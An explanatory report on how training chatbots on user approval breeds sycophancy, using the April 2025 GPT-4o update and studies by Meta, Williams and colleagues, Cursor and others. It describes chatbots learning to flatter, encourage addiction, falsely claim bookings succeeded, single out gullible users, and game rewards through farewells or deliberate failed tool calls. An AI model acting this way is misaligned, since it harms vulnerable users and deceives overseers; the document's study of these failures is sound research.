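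The effect of stakes fits the conjecture. As the potential harm from wrongful agreement went from low to high, the agreeability gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% among real users in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% among people playing a user in HH-RLHF.

The datasets differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test. Chatbot Arena has the most users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement, and its two replies usually come from different models. In Community Alignment, 37% of examples involve the user's view of themselves, compared with about 10% in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment's gap was also small among its English examples (+0.7%), so language does not seem to be the reason for it. Country and topic both matter. American annotators in that dataset favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points but disfavoured agreement with contested claims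 about the self by 14.2 points. Three members of the Meta team also helped to create Community Alignment, which had the best result.

The way users ask also affects which reply they prefer. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the preferred reply was 3.5 points more likely to be the less agreeable one. Apparently, some people who ask for candour do prefer it. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have both the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger rate the same replies.

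### People rating advice about their own conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the experiments that most resemble thumb rating. The three preregistered experiments included 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on whether the person posting is in the wrong. The voters had blamed the poster in all four cases, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to take the participant's side or to disapprove.

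Participants then rated what they had read on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
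| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Quality ratings rose by 9% to 15% across the three experiments. In the live chat and the experiment that varied tone, trust rose by 6% to 9% and the wish to return rose by 13%.

People gave these higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to mend the relationship. After the live chat, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a candid reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a user could give flattery a thumbs-up while trying to reward honesty.

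Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on quality ratings. People were rewarding replies for endorsing their actions rather than for being friendly, which suggests that making a chatbot sound less gushing would not change what users approve of.

The effect on quality ratings was moderate. The 0.46-point difference in the live chat is about a third of a standard deviation, estimated from the width of the confidence interval. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. This happens to match the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF.

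The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. The researchers included no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. In an earlier version of the paper, with the same title but only two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) said they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. Some participants in the live chat may therefore have been in the right, and a reply that took their side may have deserved its rating.

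### How a weak preference becomes a strong habit

A preference as weak as 59% could still produce a chatbot that calls selling "shit on a stick" a brilliant idea, because reinforcement learning can amplify human preferences. At its theoretical optimum, as in the earlier business-plan example, it multiplies a reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), so a small advantage in reward can become a large advantage in probability.

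Shapira and colleagues worked out how quickly a behaviour grows under this rule. Let *k* = 1/β, so that a larger *k* means stronger pressure to earn reward. (They call this quantity β, which is the reverse of the notation used here.) Let *g* be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the share of agreeing replies is

E[g] = Σ g p₀ exp(kr) ÷ Σ p₀ exp(kr)

where p₀ is a reply's starting probability and the sums cover all possible replies. Differentiating with respect to *k* gives

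dE[g]/dk = E[gr] − E[g]E[r] = Cov(g, r)

As optimisation pressure increases, agreement grows at a rate equal to its covariance with reward among the replies the model gives at that level of pressure. If a share *s* of those replies agree, the covariance is *s*(1 − *s*) times the difference in average reward between agreeing and candid replies.

If agreeing replies always earn 0.05 more reward than candid ones and start at 10% of replies, the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045. The first unit of pressure therefore adds less than half a percentage point to the share of agreeing replies. Growth speeds up until that share reaches 50%, when each unit adds about 1.25 points, then slows as fewer candid replies remain to be replaced.

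| β | Pressure (1/β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of agreeing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 148 | 94% |

At β = 0.02, the calculation is exp(0.05/0.02) = exp(2.5), or about 12. If the reward came from paired comparisons scored with the Bradley–Terry formula, an advantage of 0.05 would mean people chose the agreeable reply 51% of the time. A 59% preference would mean an advantage of about 0.36, which would almost eliminate candid replies at the same β. Real training is less extreme because engineers can rescale rewards, mix in other signals or stop before the optimum. Still, the arithmetic shows that a chatbot can flatter most users without most raters strongly preferring flattery.

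If the model never agrees wrongly to begin with, a reward for agreement cannot make wrong agreement more common, because the covariance is zero. Very good candid replies can also reverse the trend towards agreement. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while candid replies get 0, except for the best tenth, which get 2. Candid replies average only 0.2, so light training favours agreement. Once 1/β passes about 2.2, the best candid replies become common enough that agreement falls below its starting level.

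Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored the replies with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward. The proportion was similar across three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

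These scores predicted the effect of selecting replies by reward. The researchers had a second model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. The same reward can therefore improve a model on most questions while making it worse on a large minority, which may be why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in 2023.

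The evidence has two weaknesses. The instruction to support the user may have produced more encouraging prose as well as more agreement, and the reward models may have rewarded the prose. The questions also had factual answers, whereas much of the worrying behaviour in April 2025 concerned life decisions and business plans.

### What carries over to thumb ratings

None of the three datasets in Meta's study contains thumb ratings. The Chatbot Arena results apply more directly to the side-by-side choices that OpenAI had collected from ChatGPT users, since in both cases real users choose between two answers. The results therefore support the suspicion that those choices had pushed GPT-4o towards flattery before April.

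Thumb ratings probably favour agreement at least as much as side-by-side comparisons do. The person who clicks nearly always wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues think bias is greatest when people rate replies to their own prompts. In a comparison, a well-explained correction can also win because the rater sees that it is better than the flattery, but a user who sees only one reply can't make that comparison. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also rated a single reply or conversation, and they favoured the adviser who took their side.

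However, those participants all had to give ratings, while ChatGPT users choose whether to click. If people mostly rate coding help and factual answers, thumbs may largely reward accuracy, but they would still not be safe to train on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset that rewards agreement with valid claims can still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. A classifier trained on thumbs could learn from thousands of users with correct sums that "you're right" tends to precede a thumbs-up, then score a reply just as highly when it endorses someone's decision to stop taking medication.

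The size of the effect is harder to estimate. If the thumb reward is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, a 0.05 advantage for agreement could mean, for example, that raters approve of 80% of agreeing replies and 75% of candid ones. If the thumb reward has a fifth of the total weight, that advantage shrinks to 0.01, and at β = 0.02 it multiplies the odds of agreement by only 1.6. A primary reward that favoured candour by 0.0125 would cancel it. A modest bias towards agreement in the thumb ratings could therefore have been harmless while another signal opposed it, which fits OpenAI's belief that the April changes had weakened such a signal.

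Anthropic has found that users give a thumbs-up more often to conversations with Claude that could distort their judgement, but no one has published the equivalent figures for ChatGPT. OpenAI could calculate them from data it already holds, by comparing how often users gave a thumbs-up to replies that wrongly agreed with them and to replies that rightly objected.

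## Experiments that trained chatbots on user approval

Raters' mild preference for agreement suggests that a chatbot trained on their approval will become more sycophantic, but testing this requires training one. OpenAI has published no such test of GPT-4o, though two other experiments are similar. Meta trained a chatbot partly on heart reactions and tested it on live users, and a team of mostly academic researchers trained smaller models entirely on simulated users' ratings.

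### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta report that about 0.1% of replies received one. They chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were more closely linked to whether people came back. If the share of replies that a new user gave a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These links don't show that hearts measure lasting benefit, because people who already like a chatbot may both reward it and return to it.

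The team trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. A random million would have contained only about a thousand, so the team included more. The reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

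Han and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single labels instead of comparisons. They took Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful replies, kept one reply at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A classifier trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a model trained on the pairs. This is encouraging for thumb ratings, but the labels came from people who had seen both replies, so the test doesn't capture how mood and circumstances affect a real user's rating.

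For the main experiment, the team trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models. All three used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, but the weight of the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training pushed it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta then randomly assigned live users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

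| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is well supported, with a margin of error from 19% to 37%. The smaller gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the team treated every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

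Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between the scores have a clear meaning. The scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, not from the users in the trial. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 between the original model and the most heavily trained one means annotators would prefer the original's reply about 56% of the time. The loss is noticeable, but many users would not spot it in a single conversation.

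### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their replies were about as long as before. They also tried to end conversations. One greeted a user with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." When another user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

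A conversation that has gone well tends to end with thanks, a farewell and occasionally a heart from the user, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to receive a heart. The reward model learned that farewells predict hearts. During training, the chatbot could easily produce more farewells, but not the good conversations that usually came before them. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

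Farewells are the most obvious fault, but they probably account for little of the increase in hearts. At the highest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each of those extra replies had been twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2%, not 28%. The warmer tone is a more likely source of most of the gain.

In that respect, hearts differ from the ratings Cheng and colleagues collected, in which tone had no significant effect on how people judged the quality of advice. Users may give hearts more for affection than for approval. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which also received most hearts in the training data.

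Some of the gain may reflect a change in what people asked. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots with live users, warns that people adapt their prompts to the model they are using. A model can therefore improve its score by changing what users ask for. A bubbly chatbot might draw people into the kinds of chats where they give hearts, even if it handled each conversation no better than before. Han and colleagues found gains within individual use cases, so a change in what people asked is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

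The published results do not measure sycophancy or show whether Meta's model became more likely to endorse bad ideas. A chatbot can be cheerful while telling someone that a business plan is weak. The experiment does show that a rare, optional click can change a chatbot's manner when clicks make up a modest part of the reward, and that the chatbot may learn the circumstances in which people click as well as what they like.

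### Training on approval alone

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, reports experiments in which user approval was the chatbot's only reward. The team used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is much smaller than GPT-4o and which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.

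The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, the method that learns from single good-or-bad labels, and then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or violence, and rated the chatbot highly if it gave that support. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
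- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, a room or a table, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time. The simulation gave them a good experience if they went ahead, which could improve their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk.
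- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, including extreme ones. It had already been fairly sycophantic on these topics before training.

One simulated user in the therapy setting was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and advised her on how to hide it. It added, "I'm proud of you for being so proactive," which is close to what GPT-4o reportedly told the user who had stopped taking medication.

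The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had behaved well in almost all of these situations. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the chatbot happens to produce. Slightly more indulgent replies earned better ratings and became more common, so the next round started with a more indulgent chatbot.

Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. Before choosing KTO, the researchers tried a simpler method that trained the model to imitate only the highest-rated conversations. It gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

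### When only a few users reward harm

Many real people who ask for help with an addiction would not give a thumbs-up to a reply encouraging them to continue, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mix of users. Some were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval, and the rest preferred sound advice. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

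Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. The researchers gave an example from a model trained with 10% gameable users. They described a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted and feared losing his job. The chatbot told him to take a small dose to get through the week when his notes described him as heavily dependent on its guidance, but urged him not to relapse when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

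The chatbot could identify gameable users without an explicit sign of weakness. In a later test with equal numbers of each kind of user, the notes differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that users who liked red were the gameable ones. In another test, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A chatbot that is worse at telling users apart may therefore harm people who never rewarded the behaviour.

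The training method may have increased the influence of the 2% of users who were gameable. It ranked all the conversations and kept the top 6.25% as positive examples. If all the gameable users gave very high ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples. A company that trained on every thumb rating would not magnify a minority's influence in quite this way, but it could still magnify it if the minority clicked more often than other users.

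A similar experiment by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, gives weaker evidence that small groups of users can influence a model. They simulated about 20,000 therapy conversations and trained Llama 3.1 8B on users' satisfaction ratings, varying the share of "biased" users. With KTO, the rate of deceptive answers on a standard test was 27.9% with no biased users, 31.1% when a tenth were biased and 32.2% when all were. The reported percentages imply a test of fewer than 200 questions, so the first increase is only a handful of answers and could easily be due to chance.

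Hu and colleagues found a clearer effect on a separate honesty test, where the score fell from 48.0 to 41.4 when only 5% of users were biased. This suggests that bad ratings can make a model less honest outside the conversations it trained on. They didn't test whether the model learns to single out the users who reward dishonesty.

### Safety data, judges and sycophancy tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in examples from public datasets meant to teach helpful and harmless behaviour, but this did not help much, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. Most of the examples concerned other situations, so the chatbot could learn good behaviour from them and still learn that certain users reward encouragement.

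The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four forms of this filter. One judged harm from a short general instruction, another used a longer set of principles, a third scored harm from 1 to 5, and the fourth turned rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no form worked best in every case.

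In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. A remark that the weather in New York looks bad is harder to recognise as deception than a false confirmation. The judge often missed this kind of deception, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline cases. If a filter allows mild encouragement and users rate it highly, training can push the chatbot towards stronger encouragement that the filter would have removed.

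The researchers also gave the trained models two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, which check whether quiz answers and feedback on a piece of work shift towards the user's stated view. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored the same as the original model. With 2% gameable users, there was no difference from the original.

Those tests include no users tempted to relapse and no failed bookings, so they did not trigger the behavior the models had learned. However, that behavior was not completely tied to one setting, since a model trained on the advice conversations also lied consistently about bookings. Adding safety data improved some benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the added data had fixed the problem.

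### The objection that the users were simulated

These users were language models whose instructions made them reward bad behaviour, so the results may not apply to real people. A chatbot trained on ratings from a simulated user who loves to hear that gambling is a good idea will naturally recommend gambling. Real people might be annoyed, recognise a lie or not rate the reply. The researchers conceded that some details were unrealistic, including a booking tool that always failed and risky choices that made people happier with the chatbot.

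Williams and colleagues replied that they wanted to show what could happen, not how often it would. They argued that real users can reward harmful replies because people like validation, rate advice before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot has done, and that a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. They relied heavily on the 2% result, since it means that most users need not be like the simulated ones. Training a chatbot on real people's feedback in this way would have been expensive and possibly unethical, and they pointed to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators.

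This is a good answer to the claim that the experiment is irrelevant, but the 2% result covers only the therapy setting. It also depends on the susceptible minority reliably rating harmful replies highly and revealing their susceptibility in some way the chatbot can detect. The experiment is convincing evidence of what training does with such ratings, but it can't show how common they are among ChatGPT users.

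The booking result depends less on users' personalities, because even a sensible user has no reason to give a false confirmation a low rating if they can't see the error. In that setting, the simulation mainly exaggerates how often the tool fails.

### Products that learn from live users

Developers have since published more about using real users' behaviour. In the most relevant account, *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe developing 15 versions of a model for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained one reward model to predict a thumbs-up and others to predict signals such as whether the user would continue the conversation. They concluded that these reward models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

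The thumbs-up model had several faults. Users tended to rate the final answer rather than an early clarifying question, so the model favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The team compared this with ChatGPT's sycophancy. Approval rates differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could score a reply by recognising the kind of conversation. It also gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier.

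Nie and colleagues describe this as a small study and give no figures for the individual faults. But their observations come from a live product and directly concern thumbs-up reactions. They suggest that the farewell problem in Meta's earlier experiment was not limited to heart reactions.

The team kept the thumbs-up model only to help choose which of several candidate replies to use as training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of replies, but it could also be misleading. For the twelfth version, a reward model scored the new replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, a far better result than usual. But in the live trial, average engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting errors in the reward model.

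Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its coding model far more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. A course by Daily Dose of DS dates this account to March 2026. In live trials, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up.

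Cursor's model also learned to exploit its reward. Engineers originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool, so it learned to make such requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions to postpone risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rewards changed how often both Cursor's model and Meta's chatbot asked questions, regardless of whether the user needed to be asked. Meta's chatbot asked fewer, because questions rarely earned hearts.

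Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when a chatbot is trained on real users, because people trying to finish a task will complain. That is reasonable to expect in programming, where bad code eventually fails, but less so in personal advice. Someone who enjoys hearing that they were right in an argument may never complain, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often regarded sycophantic advice as objective.

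Other researchers want to train general assistants continually in a similar way. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes models trained on a fixed collection of user conversations, including users' written corrections. The researchers expect "major gains" from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users. Written corrections contain more information than a thumb rating because users can explain what was wrong, but they come only from users who noticed a problem.

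### How closely the experiments match April 2025

| | Meta's hearts | Simulated users | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Live Meta AI users | Language models playing users | Live ChatGPT users |
| Approval signal | Heart or no heart | Highest- and lowest-rated conversations | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down |
| Other rewards | Helpfulness and safety | None in the main experiment | The primary reward signal and others |
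| Weight on approval | 0, 0.1 or 0.3, with 1.0 for the rest | All of it | Unpublished |
| Rounds of training on approval | One | Several | One known round with the new reward |

Meta's experiment matches ChatGPT's users better, because its ratings also came from ordinary people who chose to click during their own conversations. But a heart probably expresses more warmth than a thumbs-up, and OpenAI's ratings included thumbs-down, which might have discouraged flattery that users found irritating. The simulated therapy users are more like the person in the most worrying April exchange, who sought support for a dangerous decision, though no one knows how many such people rated ChatGPT's replies.

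Meta's results also illustrate OpenAI's claim that new rewards had "weakened the influence" of its primary reward signal. Meta never reduced the weight on helpfulness, but adding the heart reward at a weight of 0.3 cut helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%, and the helpfulness score fell. The parallel isn't exact, because Meta applied each reward to a separate set of prompts, whereas OpenAI may have scored the same reply with several rewards. Even so, this is the clearest published case of a reward based on user approval weakening another reward in a working chatbot.

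Williams and colleagues used no competing reward and trained until approval stopped rising, so their models, as expected, became more extreme than Meta's. According to a formula derived by Shapira and colleagues, stronger optimisation will keep increasing any behaviour that earns above-average reward. GPT-4o's flattery was worse than the bubbly tone that Meta described, which could be due to more weight on the thumb reward, the other April changes or a model that was already sycophantic in March.

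The number of rounds matters because users can judge the results of earlier training only when training is repeated. In a single round, a reward model trained on past ratings has to predict how people would react to new behaviour. Bad predictions led Meta's chatbot to say goodbye to a user who had just said hello. Similar errors could explain why an update trained partly on users' approval annoyed so many of them within days. With more rounds, ChatGPT users could have corrected the flattery they disliked through thumbs-down ratings, but they would also have reinforced any flattery they enjoyed.

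## Why the tests before release passed the model

OpenAI's post of 2 May describes four kinds of check that a new version of GPT-4o had to go through before launch. The April update did well on the checks that produce numbers. Some of the staff who tried it by hand had doubts, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

### The four checks

OpenAI begins with offline evaluations, in which engineers run the new model on fixed sets of prompts, without live users. They score it on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treat the scores as a stand-in for how useful the model will be to real people. For this update the scores generally looked good, especially on the tests of behaviour, but OpenAI later said the evaluations were not "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy.

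In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to the model at length and judge whether its replies feel helpful and respectful. OpenAI uses these checks to catch problems that automated tests and trials with users might miss. This time, some designers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. They mostly cover direct harm by a malicious user and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It did not publish the update's safety results, but the update presumably passed, since OpenAI runs safety checks before it tries a model on users. Tests built around malicious users are a poor way to find flattery, because someone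 who announces that they have stopped their medication has no bad intentions and hasn't asked for anything forbidden.

In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumb ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it.

### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers narrowed many versions of the model to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests on those. Four employees told them that users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

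The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check. A member of the team said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway.

OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between good test results and the subjective doubts of its expert testers. The company said it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

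The two accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees said the team had recognised sycophancy and was discussing it by name. Both could be true if the testers discussed the problem among themselves but no one formally raised it, or if the Slack channel came later than the article implies. The difference matters because OpenAI's own rules prohibit sycophancy, which makes a complaint that names it harder to overrule than a comment that the model seemed "slightly off".

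Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, explains why good scores were likely to outweigh testers' doubts. He estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of measurements. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and when almost all of them look good, it is easy to forget what they leave out. Models that feel odd are also common, and testers can struggle to say what is wrong or whether anything is.

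Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, arguing that the expert testers should have a veto. He wrote that if they collectively think something is off, the company must at least find out why before it launches.

The case for giving testers a full veto depends partly on how often they are right. OpenAI has not said how many earlier models felt off to them and then caused no trouble. If that had happened often, overruling them in April was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Mowshowitz's more modest demand for an investigation is reasonable either way, since it would delay a release by only days or weeks. In this case the testers could apparently have named the fault, and giving the model a few dozen bad business plans would have confirmed it.

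### Training and testing on the same signal

OpenAI treated the A/B test as evidence independent of the training process, but the test partly measured what the model had learned to produce. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a company podcast episode (OpenAI, 2025) that the company trains the model to "respond in a way that would elicit more thumbs up". If that training works, the new model should win a test scored on thumbs-up, whether or not it gives better advice.

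In an invented example of the problem, a thousand users each ask for an opinion on a plan, and 700 of the plans are sound and 300 are bad. For simplicity, every user leaves a rating. Engineers compare two candidates with the current model. All three models endorse every sound plan. Candidate 1 endorses more of the bad plans than the current model does. Candidate 2 endorses no more of them, but explains its criticism better.

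| | Current model | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans endorsed | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| Plans criticised | 240 | 60 | 240 |
| Thumbs-up rate when the model endorses a plan | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Thumbs-up rate when it criticises a plan | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Total thumbs-up | 752 | 788 | 788 |

Candidate 1 gets 0.8 × 940 + 0.6 × 60 = 788 thumbs-up, and Candidate 2 gets 0.8 × 760 + 0.75 × 240 = 788. Both beat the current model by the same margin, although Candidate 1 endorses four times as many bad plans. An engineer who saw only the totals would have no reason to prefer either.

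Choosing the winner from several candidates makes this worse. Suppose that a candidate's approval score is

S = q + f

where *q* is the part due to usefulness and *f* the part due to flattery, each measured from the average candidate. If *q* and *f* vary independently and follow bell curves, the expected contribution of flattery to a score of S is

E[f | S] = S × Var(f) ÷ (Var(q) + Var(f))

If flattery (*f*) and usefulness (*q*) vary equally, flattery accounts for half of the winner's lead on average. If the spread of *f* is twice that of *q*, its variance is four times as large, and flattery accounts for 80% of the lead on average. Adding a thumb reward to only some recipes tends to widen the spread of flattery. The spread of usefulness, as users perceive it, may have been narrow. Several employees later told The Information that improvements in the model's intelligence didn't seem to matter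 to most people using ChatGPT.

OpenAI may have rewarded the model for users' approval in training, used that approval to choose among the final candidates, and then cited it as the reason to launch. If users tended to approve of flattery, that bias would have affected all three steps.

The A/B test was still worth running, because a live trial can expose behavior that the reward model scores highly but real users don't. But in Meta's experiment with hearts, the predictions did track what live users later did, and a trial can't reveal a fault that users reward.

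The other measurements in the trial offered little protection against sycophancy. Users choosing between two replies also tend to favour the agreeable one, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on such choices for some time. The Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low reports that these comparisons produced an internal score called the "win rate". Return visits are less directly tied to the thumb reward, but Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to go back to an adviser that took their side. If flattery raises every measure, their agreement adds little evidence that a model is better.

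Average ratings can also hide rare but serious harm, because a little more praise might please nearly everyone and badly hurt a few. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves someone deciding to stop a medical treatment. A trial with a million conversations would include about a hundred of these, and if users rated one in a hundred, engineers would have about one rating to go on. Mowshowitz makes the related point that this kind of feedback goes wrong when the change that improves a typical conversation isn't the one that gives the best results overall.

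### The missing sycophancy test

OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec included a rule against it and, in a passage quoted by Fortune, warned that sycophancy "erodes trust". The company had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not yet made this work part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a sycophancy test was already in development.

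Such tests already existed; Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone can download, one from Anthropic and one connected with the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues.

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have had a test for sycophancy. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he asked what it would have shown. The published sycophancy tests mostly cover facts, political opinions and feedback on writing, while the April model's worst replies praised foolish plans and risky decisions. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval often did no worse than the original model on two of these tests, even after learning to encourage addiction, so the April model might have passed as well.

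A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the fault. Users found it within a day or two by describing silly business ideas and reading the replies. OpenAI could have given the same prompts to HH and the March model and counted how often each one endorsed the idea. The test would also have needed a stricter pass mark than "no worse than the last version", because the March model was already sycophantic.

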